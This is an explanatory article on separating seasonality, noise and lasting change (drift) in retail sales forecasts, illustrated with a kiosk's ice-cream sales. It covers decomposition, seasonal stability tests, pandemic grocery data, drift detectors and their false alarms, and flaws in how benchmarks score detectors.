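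The narrow definition is more useful to a forecaster because it separates changes that a fixed seasonal model can handle from those it can't. The broad one is more useful for describing how a process behaves over time. The two are compatible if the seller asks separately whether the distribution changed, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and whether the model needs to change. An ordinary summer changes the distribution, but it is foreseeable, and a seller whose model has a seasonal curve can leave the model as it is. The supermarket's unannounced arrival also changes the distribution, but the model needs to change because nobody could have foreseen it.

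## How can past sales reveal which of the three is present?

A seller with only one year of records, like the kiosk in its first year, can't tell a seasonal change from a one-off change. The Australian Bureau of Statistics makes the same point about national figures in *Changes in the seasonality of Retail Turnover* (2024).

A second year of sales gives one comparison for each week. Suppose week 17 brings 340 units in the first year and 290 in the second. Two figures from the same source typically differ by 35 units, so noise could explain the gap of 50. A much larger gap would show that something had changed, but not for how long. If sales peak in week 28 in one year and week 31 in the next, the season may have moved for good or it may move every year. A peak in week 31 of the third year would make a permanent move more likely, while a return to week 28 would suggest that the peak moves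 from year to year, but neither would be conclusive.

Forecasting software will fit a seasonal model to very little data. *Know your time series*, a chapter of a demand-forecasting textbook, puts the minimum for seasonal exponential smoothing at 17 months of monthly data or nine quarters of quarterly data. Each figure is the number of periods in a year plus five, because the model must estimate one value per period, a starting level, a slope and three smoothing rates. By the same count, weekly data need 57 weeks, which include only five weeks of the year twice.

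According to the same chapter, forecasters with too little data are much more likely to find a season that doesn't exist than to miss a real one. If a product has no season and the seller's usual noise, then after two years the average for its best week of the year will typically be about 40 units above its overall average, and the average for its worst week about 40 below. *Minimum Sample Size Requirements for Seasonal Forecasting Models* (Hyndman and Kostenko, 2007) gives no simple rule for how much data is enough, because the answer depends on how noisy the series is.

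### Splitting sales into trend, season and remainder

With several years of records, the seller can separate the slow movement of sales from the yearly pattern and see what remains. A common method is STL, short for seasonal-trend decomposition using loess. Loess is a way of smoothing that fits a level or a short line around each point and gives the nearest observations the most weight. R Documentation's *Seasonal Decomposition of Time Series by Loess* describes the version in the statistical software R, which works like this on weekly sales:

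1. The seller supplies the sales in order, the number of weeks in a cycle, and a seasonal window, which is the number of years to smooth over at a time. The window should be an odd number of at least 7. The alternative setting, "periodic", makes the season the same every year.
2. The program collects all the week 1s into one short series, all the week 2s into another, and so on. It smooths each series across the years, or simply averages it under the "periodic" setting. The results form the season.
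3. It subtracts the season from sales and smooths what is left from week to week. This gives the trend.
4. It moves any overall level out of the season and into the trend, so that the season only describes departures from the average.
5. It repeats these steps, usually twice in all, using the latest trend to improve the season and the latest season to improve the trend.
6. It subtracts both from sales. What is left is the remainder.

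The decomposition puts the usual July rise in sales in the seasonal component and a coach party's purchases in the remainder. A film crew's order for 200 ice creams could also distort the seasonal and trend components, so R has a robust setting that gives less weight to weeks with very large remainders.

The effect of the supermarket's arrival belongs in the trend, but a smooth trend can't fall suddenly. With a seasonal window of seven years, R by default smooths the trend in weekly data over 101 weeks. If the kiosk's average weekly sales abruptly drop by 60 units, the trend passes through the middle of the drop, so the remainders average about +30 just before the change and −30 just after it. Noise wouldn't produce a long run of positive remainders followed by a long run of negative ones, so the seller should plot the remainders in date order as well as check their size.

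The supermarket also changes the seasonal component in this calculation. A fifth of sales is 100 units in the peak week but 20 in the quietest week, so the seasonal swing shrinks from 200 units to 160. Taking logarithms of sales before the decomposition avoids this. Losing a fifth of sales lowers the logarithm by 0.22 in every week, so the change appears only in the trend.

STL requires the length of the cycle as an input. *LGTD* (2026) presents a decomposition that doesn't. It assigns long-term movement to the trend and recurring local patterns to the season, and its running time grows linearly with the length of the record. The paper acknowledges that real data don't always determine a unique split between trend and season. A shop that knows its cycle lasts a year has little reason to discard that information.

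### A season that is too flexible or too rigid

The seasonal window determines where a change in the season shows up. Suppose the seller has ten years of records, and the peak moves permanently from week 30 to week 27 after the fifth year.

Under the "periodic" setting, the program averages the two seasonal patterns into one that peaks halfway between them. The rest of the seasonal pattern stays in the remainder as a wave about 36 units high. Around April, remainders average about −36 in the first five years and +36 in the last five. The typical size of the remainder rises from 25 to about 36 units, so a seller who looked only at that number would conclude sales had become noisier.

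With a seven-year window, the seasonal component changes gradually from one pattern to the other. This removes much of the shift from the remainder, so a seller who checks only the trend and remainder may miss the drift. Plotting one week's seasonal values across the years still reveals it. For week 17, the values start near zero and end about 70 units higher.

A flexible season also picks up more noise. Averaging ten years leaves about 8 units of noise in each week's seasonal value, while averaging three leaves about 14. It therefore helps to run the decomposition with both a rigid and a flexible season. If a pattern remains after the rigid version but not after the flexible one, the season has probably changed. If neither version leaves a pattern, the seller has no reason to prefer the flexible one.

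Forecasting models built around decomposition have a similar weakness. Most rely on fairly stable cycles and so adapt poorly when the frequency or timing shifts, according to *PULSE* (2026), which proposes a way to forecast series whose phase changes over time.

### Does the peak move more than noise would move it?

The seller can test the timing directly by fitting the sine and cosine regression to each year separately and calculating the peak week from the coefficients. Suppose five years give peaks in weeks 28, 31, 30, 33 and 28, with an average of 30 and a standard deviation of 2.1 weeks. Noise would make the fitted peaks differ a little even if the true peak never moved, so the seller needs to estimate how much variation noise alone would cause.

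With n weekly observations, each of the two coefficients has a standard error of σ√(2/n), which is 25√(2/52), or about 4.9 units. An error of this size at right angles to a wave of height A turns the wave by 4.9/200, or about 0.025 radians. The wave advances by ω = 2π/52, or about 0.12 radians, each week. Dividing the first angle by the second converts the error into weeks:

standard error of the peak week = σ√(2/n) / (Aω) ≈ 0.2 weeks

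The actual spread is about ten times as large, so the timing does vary. This conclusion doesn't depend much on whether the noise is independent from week to week. If noise carried over so strongly that 52 observations held only as much information as 13 independent ones, the standard error would double to 0.4 weeks. The film crew's order in week 17 also makes little difference, because it would bring the fitted peak forward by only 0.3 weeks.

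The size of the seasonal swing matters more. For a product whose sales rise and fall by only 20 units over the year, the standard error is 2 weeks, and noise alone could easily produce the same five peaks.

Five years of data are enough to show that the date varies, but not to measure precisely by how much. If the true dates follow a bell curve, a 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from 1.3 to 6.1 weeks. Ten years of data with the same spread would narrow the interval to 1.5 to 3.9 weeks.

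Peaks in weeks 28, 29, 30, 31 and 32 of five successive years have a smaller standard deviation, 1.6 weeks, but their order suggests a lasting shift. Five different values can occur in 120 orders, only two of which rise or fall throughout, so chance would produce such a sequence one time in 60. If the date varies randomly around week 30, the best guess for the sixth year's peak is week 30, but if the shift continues, the best guess is week 33. For a season of the seller's size, a three-week error in timing causes a typical miss of 51 units.

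One chance in 60 is suggestive but not conclusive, especially for a shop that checks many products. Among 60 products whose peaks vary randomly, one on average will show a perfect sequence. A known cause, such as a kiosk that has opened a week later every spring, would strengthen the case.

The seller can check the season's height in a similar way. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), which describes a benchmark for forecasting models, measures each cycle's range as the gap between its 10th and 90th percentiles. It treats a season as time-varying only if there are at least eight usable cycles with sufficiently similar shapes and their ranges have a relative spread of at least 0.15. Five summers would be too few, and a season that changed only its date wouldn't qualify because the procedure tests for changes in height.

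### What each test takes as its starting hypothesis

A statistical test rejects its starting hypothesis only when the data strongly contradict it. A few years of sales seldom provide evidence that strong, so the choice of starting hypothesis can decide the result. Bryson and Cornwall (2026), in *The Seasons They Are A-Changin'*, found more than a dozen definitions of seasonality in economics and statistics. They explain that a series can be seasonal on one test and not on another without either test being at fault, because the tests check different properties.

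| Method | Starting hypothesis | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Kruskal–Wallis | Every season has the same median | Some seasons sell more than others |
| HEGY | The seasonal pattern wanders | The pattern keeps returning to a fixed form |
| Canova–Hansen | The seasonal pattern is stable | The pattern wanders |
| BFAST | The trend and season follow the same equations throughout | An equation changes at some date |
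| Hinder and colleagues' check | One periodic curve fits the whole record | Smoothed residuals still contain a pattern |

A seasonal pattern wanders when each year's pattern is the previous year's plus random changes that never fade. Statisticians call this a seasonal unit root. The HEGY and Canova–Hansen tests start from opposite hypotheses about whether one is present. With a short sales record, both tests may fail to reject their hypotheses, so a seller who ran only one could end up believing that test's starting hypothesis. Running both would show that the data are too weak to decide.

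The Canova–Hansen test fits one fixed seasonal pattern to the whole record, then multiplies each residual by the seasonal inputs and keeps a running total. The total stays near zero if the pattern is stable, because positive and negative errors cancel, but moves far from zero if the pattern has changed, because neighbouring years then have similar errors. The seasonal inputs can be dummy variables or waves, according to R Documentation's *Canova and Hansen Test for Seasonal Stability*.

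This makes the test better suited to the steady sequence of peaks, from 28 to 32, than to the irregular one. When the peak date varies randomly from year to year, an early season is as likely as not to be followed by a late one, and their errors partly cancel in the running total. A seller could therefore get a "stable" result for a season whose timing varies by two weeks.

Canova and Hansen (1995), in *Are Seasonal Patterns Constant over Time?*, applied their test to three sets of seasonal variables and found that the patterns changed over time in most cases. Canova and Ghysels, in *Changes in seasonal patterns*, also found unstable seasonal patterns in macroeconomic data, and many of the changes coincided with stages of the business cycle. These results are evidence against assuming that a long economic series has a fixed seasonal pattern. They are weaker evidence about a single kiosk,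 whose five years of sales might not include a recession.

BFAST, short for "breaks for additive season and trend", searches for dates of abrupt change. It first estimates the season with STL and subtracts it from the data. It then looks for dates at which a straight-line trend changes its level or slope, subtracts the resulting trend, and looks for dates at which the seasonal pattern changes. It repeats the two searches until the dates stop changing. In the logarithms of the seller's sales, the supermarket's arrival should appear as a break in the trend, and the permanent move from week 30 to week 27 should appear as a break in the season. BFAST is poorly suited to a peak that moves randomly every year, because each year would need its own segment.

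Hinder and colleagues turned their idea of consistency, which treats drift as a change that one model can't cover, into a check for noisy data. It has three steps:

1. Fit a curve that describes the whole record, such as a periodic wave with a linear trend.
2. At each time, average the residuals of the k nearest observations.
3. Square these averages and take their mean.

If the fitted seasonal curve is right, the residuals contain only noise, and their k-week averages should have a mean square of about σ²/k. Suppose instead that one year's season is three weeks early, the next year's is three weeks late, and the seller fits a single wave to both. The residuals then also contain a slow wave with a mean square of about 2,500. Without averaging, the total is about 3,100, five times the 625 from noise alone. Averaging nine weeks at a time reduces the noise to 69 but hardly affects the slow wave,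 so the total is more than 30 times what noise alone would give.

A small k leaves too much noise, but a large one smooths away the pattern the seller is looking for. Averaging 52 weeks, for example, would remove a yearly wave almost entirely. Hinder and colleagues prove that the measure approaches the true error of the fitted curve if k grows with the length of the record but becomes an ever smaller share of it.

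In the experiments where only this check detected a shift in timing, two of the other methods missed it even though the researchers had specified exactly where to test for it. Two standard tests for stationarity did quite well when the average jumped or the cycle slowed down. The new check had an advantage because its fitted curve could represent the undisturbed cycle. A seller who fits a curve of the wrong shape will find structure in the residuals even if nothing has changed.

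### Grocery sales in the 2020 pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic changed demand at a known time, so it is a good case for comparing a changed level with a changed season. In *How did COVID-19 change what people buy*, Zuokas, Gul and Lim (2022) studied 150 product categories at a Dutch supermarket chain with over 20% of the market. They fitted four seasonal forecasting models to pre-pandemic sales, averaged the forecasts, and measured how far actual sales exceeded them.

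During the panic buying from 11 to 24 March 2020, sales were 30.6% above the forecast. Over the rest of the pandemic period they were 5.4% above it. The excess fell to 1.5% between the first and second waves, when the government loosened its restrictions. In the terms of the kiosk example, panic buying was a blip, and the smaller rise was a change of level that lasted about as long as people had to stay at home.

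The forecasts already included the usual seasonal pattern, so a constant excess of 5% would have meant that the same pattern continued at a higher level. In some categories, however, the gap between sales and forecasts varied over the year. One group of drinks sold more than expected only in summer, which the researchers attributed to people spending their holidays in the Netherlands. Snack bars sold 30% less than expected in April 2020, when schools were closed. The seasonal pattern had changed in these categories, but one pandemic summer isn't enough to tell whether the changes would have lasted.

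Forecast error also limits what we can conclude about a single category. The models' average error was 1.5% for cat food and 6.6% for cereal, so sales 5% above the forecast in one four-week period would be unusual for cat food but not for cereal. Forecast error could not explain the change in hand soap, which sold at about nine times its usual rate during the panic buying and stayed 83% above the forecast afterwards.

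American grocery sales also stayed high. McLaughlin, Stevens and colleagues (2022) found that inflation-adjusted food retail sales were roughly 10% higher over the first two years of the pandemic than before it. The mix of products had roughly returned to normal by March 2021. USDA Economic Research Service's *U.S. food sales follow seasonal patterns* shows a clear yearly pattern from September 2022 to December 2025, with a December rise that is strongest in food for the home. The holiday peak was therefore present after the pandemic, but this alone doesn't show that sales in the rest of the year had returned to their old pattern.

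Other businesses had a much larger change in level. *Fast Forecasting of Unstable Data Streams for On-Demand Service Platforms* studies hourly orders on a delivery platform and uses a change-point method to search each delivery area's full record for breaks.

In this 2023 paper, the breaks clustered around the first lockdown. Orders dropped sharply for several weeks and then grew until the end of the record, reaching several times their earlier level in most areas. An average of the old and new levels would not have fit either period.

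A seasonal pattern can also change only in its rise or only in its fall. US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) figures show this for retail jobs, where shops hire for the holidays and lay people off afterwards.

| Holiday season | Hired, October to December | Laid off, January and February |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 560,000 | 693,000 |
| 2019–20 | 625,000 | 665,000 |
| 2020–21 | 634,000 | 507,000 |
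| 2021–22 | 602,000 | 434,000 |

Between the first season and the last, hiring before the holidays barely changed, but layoffs afterward fell by more than a third. A forecaster who checked only the date and size of the December peak would have missed the drop in layoffs.

### Black Friday and a lasting change of shape

In Australia, the pandemic overlapped with a slower change in the seasonal pattern of retail spending. Non-food spending around Christmas had followed a fairly stable pattern for much of the previous 20 years. Lockdowns then caused extreme movements, which the Australian Bureau of Statistics judged to be temporary. Meanwhile, Black Friday grew from a one-day online event into a sale that some shops extended across November. Some clothing sales moved from October and January into November, while December sales stayed about the same.

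Forecasters knew the date of Black Friday, but its growing effect was harder to foresee, and to that extent the change was drift in the narrow sense. The change was milder in France. Insee's *Holiday Season, Sales, "Black Friday"* reports that retail seasonality had changed little overall, although Black Friday lifted November sales, especially online and by mail order.

ABS estimates its seasonal factors from the current year and the three before it, so the factors adjust gradually to a new pattern. If all four years counted equally, a permanent November rise of 100 units would add 25 units to the seasonal factor in the first year, 50 in the second and 75 in the third. The rest of the rise would look like unusually strong demand until the fourth year.

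When a pattern changes abruptly and then settles, ABS can instead insert a "seasonal break", which applies the old pattern before a date and the new one after it. It did this in 2019 for some retail categories, to account for the first effects of Black Friday from 2017. By January 2024, it had evidence that November sales had jumped again over the previous two years. It decided against a second break because it didn't yet have enough stable data to measure one.

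## How can a live alarm avoid mistaking a season or noise for drift?

The Australian statisticians could wait years before deciding whether Black Friday had permanently changed November, but a seller who orders stock every week has to decide from the figures available so far. A drift detector automates this check by raising an alarm when recent data or forecast errors no longer seem to come from the same source as before.

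Most detectors don't account for the time of year, so they treat the start of summer like any other change. They also run again with each new batch of data, which raises the chance that noise will trigger a false alarm.

### How common detectors work

Some detectors compare recent data with a reference period. For every possible sales figure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test computes the share of weeks in each period at or below that figure, then finds the largest gap between the two shares. The gap is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if the two sets of figures don't overlap. Khan and Sadaoui describe a detector that applies this test to an older and a newer window of n forecast errors each. It raises an alarm when the gap exceeds √(−ln α / n), where α is the significance level. With 30 errors in each window and α = 0.05, the gap must exceed 0.32.

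The population stability index (PSI), common in credit scoring, sorts the data into bins. If bin i holds a share qᵢ of the reference data and pᵢ of the recent data, then

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

If half of all weeks used to be busy and 70% are busy now, the population stability index is 0.17, which is below the common alarm threshold of 0.2.

Cumulative sums, or CUSUM, add up small deviations that all point the same way. Let zₜ be the gap between actual and expected sales in week t, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. To watch for a fall, the seller updates a running total each week:

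Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ − zₜ − k)

The allowance k keeps small misses from adding to the total, and the maximum keeps good weeks from offsetting later misses. The alarm sounds when the total exceeds a threshold h. A second total, with the sign of zₜ reversed, detects a rise. The Page–Hinkley test works similarly but measures deviations from the average of all the data so far, so nobody has to specify the expected level beforehand.

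ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent observations and looks for a place to cut it into an older and a newer part with clearly different averages. If it finds one, it raises an alarm and drops the older part. For data between 0 and 1, the averages of parts with n₀ and n₁ observations must differ by more than

√(ln(4n/δ) / 2m), where n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here δ sets how readily the detector raises false alarms. With δ = 0.05 and a year of weekly figures split into two halves, the averages of the halves must differ by 0.57, more than half the scale, for ADWIN to signal a change. With a year of daily figures, they must differ by only 0.24. ADWIN therefore suits a kiosk with daily records much better than one with weekly totals.

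### Every July looks like drift from January

The seller's sales average about 400 units more in July than in January, a difference of 16 standard deviations of the noise. If the reference period is January, every detector described above that has enough data will raise an alarm by July each year.

Comparing four weeks of January with four weeks of July gives a Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap of 1, because every July figure is higher than every January figure. Chance alone would separate two sets of four this completely only 2.9% of the time, so the test rejects "no change" at the 5% level. The PSI is not finite when a bin is empty in one period, so its reported size depends on the small number the software substitutes for the zero. A CUSUM set to January's level, with k = 0.5 and h = 5, raises an alarm in week 12 even without noise.

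Updating the reference doesn't solve the problem. The detector in *What Changed?* (2026) replaces its reference with the latest data after each alarm. For the kiosk, this would make March the new reference, and sales in May would set off another alarm. ADWIN could do more damage. On daily sales scaled from zero to the equivalent of 600 units a week, the summer and winter halves of the year differ by 0.42, well above the required 0.24. ADWIN would then drop the older half, which contains the only record of the next season.

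In *Real-time Drift Detection on Time-series Data*, Ramanan, Tahmasbi and colleagues (2021) describe the same confusion between seasonal variation and drift in firewall logs. They propose a detector that allows for seasonal variation and doesn't need feedback on whether past predictions were right, since that feedback seldom arrives in time.

### Comparing with the same weeks of earlier years

The simplest way to avoid mistaking a season for drift is to compare this July with past Julys. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Seasonal false alarms in customer churn and decline early-warning systems*, measured the effect of this. Their company runs a marketplace for business services, and its warning system had flagged a customer as shrinking whose spending was at an all-time high. The system counted a decline whenever spending over six months was at most half that of the previous six months. They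 changed it to compare each six months with the same months of the previous year.

In sales records for 2,000 combinations of product and Walmart store, 37% of the apparent declines disappeared under the new comparison, as did 69% of those in visitor nights in Australian regions. Some of these declines may have been real. In about a quarter of the Walmart cases that disappeared, the previous year had also been poor, which could have hidden a true fall. In artificial data with no real declines and the strongest season tested, the old comparison falsely showed a decline in 27.3% of cases and the new one in at most 0.03%.

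Islam and Mohammed studied the labels used to train a warning model, not drift detectors, but labels and detectors both depend on the choice of reference period. They also found that calendar inputs couldn't correct for a bad comparison. A model trained on the old labels ranked real declines worse than chance, and adding the month as an input made no difference.

The remedy has several weak points:

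- **It needs more history.** Their comparison takes 18 months of records instead of 12, so a new kiosk would have to wait.
- **An odd year does damage twice.** If a film crew bought 200 ice creams last April, an ordinary week this April looks 200 units short.
- **Growth hides losses.** If the kiosk grows by 10% a year, losing a tenth of its customers leaves July sales almost where they were a year ago. In artificial data growing by 1% a month, the year-earlier comparison caught 70% of real declines, against 86% for the old one.
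- **Holidays move.** Comparing the same weeks puts an Easter week against an ordinary one. Islam and Mohammed suggest matching the phase of the relevant cycle instead, but didn't test this.

Even when the seasonal peak shifted by four months over six years, the year-earlier comparison produced false declines in only 0.23% of cases. But it was set to detect sales halving over six months. A seller watching for a 20% fall in four April weeks has much less protection from false alarms, because a season that arrives three weeks late lowers sales in week 17 by 24%.

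### Removing the season from the data

Another option is to remove the season from the sales figures before running the detector. Baier, Kellner and colleagues (2020), in *Switching Scheme*, did this with hourly taxi demand in New York. They removed the daily and weekly patterns from the raw demand by seasonal differencing, which subtracts the figure from one cycle earlier, and then ran two detectors on the result.

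Subtracting last year's figure for the same week raises the noise from 25 to 35 units and makes a permanent loss look temporary. In the year after the supermarket arrives, every difference is about minus one-fifth of normal sales. After that, both years include the loss and the differences return to zero, so a detector that misses the change in the first year will probably never find it.

Estimating a seasonal pattern and subtracting it avoids the second problem but takes longer to set up. Islam and Mohammed needed 30 months of records to estimate a separate pattern for each customer or product. Subtracting these patterns removed all the false declines from artificial data with a stable season. On the Walmart data and their own company's data, where seasonal patterns changed over time, event rates still varied over the calendar year two to more than three times as much as they did with the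 year-earlier comparison. Sharing one pattern across all series needed only 18 months of records. But in artificial data whose series peaked in different months, it produced false declines in 9.5% of cases, slightly more than the 9.2% without adjustment.

### Watching the forecast's residuals

A seller who already has a seasonal forecast can run the detector on its residuals. If the forecast is right, they contain only noise, in January as in July, and the forecast can also allow for Easter, promotions and growth. But faults in the forecast, such as a seasonal curve of the wrong shape, also affect the detector. And a model that is refitted every week may adjust to a slow loss of customers before the loss shows in the residuals.

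Measuring residuals on the wrong scale can also make a season look like drift. Some detectors accept only right or wrong, so Baier and colleagues counted a taxi forecast as right if it came within 10% of actual demand. For the seller, 10% is about 10 units in late January and 50 in late July. Even a perfect seasonal curve would then be counted wrong in about 69% of late January weeks and 5% of late July weeks, so the error rate would change with the season. Dividing each residual by the usual standard deviation for that time of year prevents this.

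On properly scaled residuals, CUSUM can quickly detect the supermarket's effect on sales. Losing a fifth of the customers in week 43 lowers sales by 60 units, or 2.4 standard deviations. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, and ignoring noise, the cumulative sum passes the threshold in the third week. If the same loss came in week 4, when it lowers sales by only 20 units, the alarm would take ten weeks.

### A season that arrives three weeks late

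Suppose instead that the kiosk keeps all its customers but the whole season runs three weeks late. The seller uses the normal curve, and the running total for a fall starts the year at zero. Without noise, it develops like this:

| Week | Forecast | Actual sales | Miss in standard deviations | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 113 | 100 | −0.52 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 123 | 102 | −0.86 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 135 | 106 | −1.18 | 1.06 |
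| 10 | 150 | 113 | −1.49 | 2.05 |
| 11 | 167 | 123 | −1.78 | 3.33 |
| 12 | 186 | 135 | −2.04 | 4.87 |
| 13 | 207 | 150 | −2.27 | 6.64 |

The total crosses the threshold of 5 in week 13, at the end of March. Noise would typically move that date by a week or two. The alarm is correct under Žliobaitė's 2010 definition, but the seller can learn from it only that sales are running below forecast.

A permanent loss of a quarter of the customers, starting in week 7, would look almost the same as a late season. From week 7 to week 13, expected sales under the two explanations never differ by more than 15 units, well below the 25 units of noise in a single week. The formula shifts the whole year's seasonal pattern, so sales in early January would also have been up to 37 units above forecast, which hints at a late season. But if a cold March had delayed only the spring rise, January sales would have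 been normal, leaving the forecaster without that hint.

| Week | Forecast | Season three weeks late | A quarter of customers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 207 | 150 | 155 |
| 17 | 300 | 229 | 225 |
| 24 | 450 | 393 | 337 |
| 30 | 500 | 487 | 375 |
| 44 | 276 | 348 | 207 |

The two explanations imply different sales in June and July. If sales in week 30 are close to 487, the kiosk hasn't lost a quarter of its customers for good. But they may have left in spring and come back, for example because roadworks closed the street until July. Autumn sales distinguish this from a late season. Returning customers would bring sales back to the forecast, whereas a late season lifts them above it, by 72 units in week 44. The total used to detect a rise then crosses its threshold in week 39, and this second alarm has the same cause as the first.

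A residual detector with a fixed seasonal curve will often mistake an early or late season for drift. A shift of one week is eventually enough to reach the alarm threshold, and if the season is late, this happens in week 24. If the timing varies with a standard deviation of three weeks, the season is at least a week early or late in about three years out of four.

### What happens when the seller tests every week

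Noise sets off alarms even when the forecast is perfect. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time the seller runs it, so weekly tests produce 2.6 false alarms on average over 52 weeks. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 52 weekly tests, this lowers the level from 0.05 to about 0.001. The chance of any false alarm in a year falls to 5%, but real changes become harder to detect. When sales are truly 60 units below forecast, the ordinary test raises an alarm in 67% of weeks and the corrected test in 18%.

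CUSUM makes better use of the data because it combines evidence from successive weeks. With k = 0.5, h = 5 and independent, normally distributed noise, the two totals together give a false alarm about once every nine years. If the noise carries over from one week to the next, false alarms are much more frequent, because several bad weeks in a row become more likely even without a lasting cause.

How much the seller should trust an alarm also depends on how often real changes happen. If the kiosk's demand changes permanently once every five years, the weekly 5% test gives 13 false alarms for each real change, while CUSUM gives about one for every two real changes.

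Some newer tests are designed for continuous checking. One type works like a bet against "no change", with a stake that grows when the data look unusual. If nothing has changed, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 5%, no matter how often anyone checks. In *What Changed?*, a test of this type raised no false alarms but took 20% longer to detect changes.

### False alarms in a month without drift

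Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, counted false alarms over 30 simulated days, using census records with 14 features, such as age, rather than sales data. Each day's batch was a random sample from the reference data, so there was no drift or seasonality and every alarm was false. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Records per day | PSI, days with an alarm | Kolmogorov–Smirnov, days with an alarm |
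|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

Small batches explain part of the PSI's poor result. With ten bins and a large reference set, the index averages about 9/n by chance alone for a batch of n records. At 50 records this average is 0.18, just below the alarm level of 0.2, so at least one of 14 features is almost certain to exceed that level. At 100 records the average is only 0.09, so something else must have caused the alarms that continued. Rare categories missing from a day's batch are a likely cause, because a nearly empty bin can add a lot to the index.

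The Kolmogorov–Smirnov false alarm counts look too low for an uncorrected test. Testing 14 independent features at the 5% level would produce a false alarm on about 15 days out of 30. Singh writes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but his tables show identical counts with and without it. The software may have applied the correction both times.

A low number of false alarms isn't enough to recommend a detector. Maximum mean discrepancy, another method in the study, raised almost none but also missed nearly all the drift that Singh added in a separate experiment. The batch sizes could also be too large for small businesses. A kiosk with one sales figure a week needs almost a year to collect 50 records and nearly four years to collect 200.

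### Why frequent false alarms can improve a score

When nobody knows where the real drifts are, researchers often judge a detector by the accuracy of a model that restarts after each alarm. One of the most popular tests is the Electricity dataset, which has 45,312 half-hourly records from New South Wales in the 1990s. The task is to predict whether the price will be above or below its average over the last 24 hours.

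*How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation* (Žliobaitė, 2013) showed that judging a drift detector by its model's accuracy can reward a worthless detector. Prices in the benchmark stay up or down for long stretches, so repeating the last answer is right 85% of the time, compared with 51% if the answers were independent. Žliobaitė paired a detector that raises alarms at random with a model that ignores all the inputs and predicts the most common answer since the last alarm. With no alarms, the model always predicts "down" and is right 58% of the time. With an alarm after every record, it repeats the last answer and is right 85% of the time. Between these two extremes, accuracy rose with the number of false alarms.

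The seller's busy and quiet weeks have the same property. Without noise, sales cross the 300-unit line only twice a year, so predicting that next week will be like this one is right about 96% of the time. A detector that restarted the model every week would seem excellent.

Bifet, Read and colleagues (2013), in *Pitfalls in Benchmarking Data Stream Classification and How to Avoid Them*, collected 16 published results on Electricity and found that only 6 beat repeating the last answer. They proposed a score that takes this simple rule as its zero point:

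κ⁺ = (p₀ − p′ₑ) / (1 − p′ₑ)

Here p₀ is the model's accuracy and p′ₑ is the accuracy of repeating the last answer. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) reports 81.23% for a simple classifier with a drift detector and 85.33% for repeating the last answer. The classifier's κ⁺ is therefore −0.28, despite its 81% accuracy. The same paper finds the problem in two other popular datasets, Forest Covertype and Poker-hand. On all three datasets, *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2017) found that detectors that raised more alarms usually led to higher accuracy, and attributed this to the long runs of identical answers.

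Part of this dependence in Electricity is seasonal. Bifet and colleagues found that the similarity between answers peaks every 48 records, or 24 hours, because people use electricity in a daily rhythm. An alarm that simply went off at the same hour each day might therefore improve the score. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift* (2012) reported that its detector made two classifiers considerably more accurate on this dataset, but acknowledged that its simple model ignored possible seasonal trends. The improvement therefore doesn't establish that the detector was finding drift.

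### Do the 2026 benchmarks include seasons?

Recent benchmarks have better scoring rules, but they hardly test whether a detector can ignore a known season. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) compared 14 detectors on seven real datasets, including Electricity. They shuffled the records before adding drift at known points, so that unknown drifts already in the data wouldn't distort the results. Shuffling also removes the seasons, and they list the loss of temporal structure as a limitation.

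In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) tested ten detectors on 16 datasets. Several datasets have "Sine" in their names, but the sine wave describes the boundary between two classes, not a seasonal pattern. They count further alarms soon after a detected drift as "repeated" rather than false. They also argue that only rising errors should trigger an alarm. This would suit a seller who runs the detector on the size of forecast errors, but not one who needs to know their direction.

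Page–Hinkley performed differently in the two benchmarks. Iovine and colleagues found that it was slow but raised few false alarms, which helped give it a competitive overall score. Cerqueira and colleagues found it among the worst detectors, even after tuning. The benchmarks use different data and scoring rules, so a seller can't assume that either ranking would hold for ice-cream sales.

Khan and Sadaoui used the Electricity dataset in its usual role, but they didn't compare their detectors with a baseline that repeats the last answer. With a simple classifier, nine of the eleven detectors that restart a single model got the same score to two decimal places, and the other two shared a slightly lower score, so the dataset was of little use for telling them apart.

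A seller can fill this gap with a simulation. *What Changed?* first adjusts each detector on data without drift until it raises no false alarms, then compares how well the detectors find real changes. The seller could do the same with artificial years generated from the sales formula, including early and late seasons if those shouldn't trigger an alarm. Removing a fifth of the simulated customers would then show how long each detector takes to respond.

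## What should a forecaster do in each case?

After an alarm or a run of misses, the seller knows that the forecast is off. The right response depends on the cause.

| Cause | Change to the forecast | Past sales to use | Extra stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known season | Add calendar inputs | Several whole years | Enough for noise |
| Noise | None, or average over more weeks | As many comparable weeks as possible | Enough for noise |
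| Season with uncertain timing | Re-estimate the timing as the season begins | Whole years for the shape, this year's sales for the timing | More in spring and autumn, until the timing is clear |
| Lasting change | Retrain, or give old records less weight | Recent weeks for whatever changed, older years for the rest | More until the new level is clear |

The right response to one cause can do harm when the cause is different. Extra stock protects against noise, for example, but after the supermarket arrives it only adds to the waste. A seller who keeps forecasting 300 units for a week when customers now buy 240, and adds 32 for safety, has about 92 units left over.

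### What a 13-week window forgets

Suppose the seller worries about drift and forecasts each week's sales as a plain average of the previous 13 weeks. The forecast for week 17 then averages weeks 4 to 16 and comes to 165 units, when expected sales are 300. Over the year, this method's RMSE is about 114 units, more than twice that of the four-week average and more than four times that of a seasonal curve fitted to two years of data.

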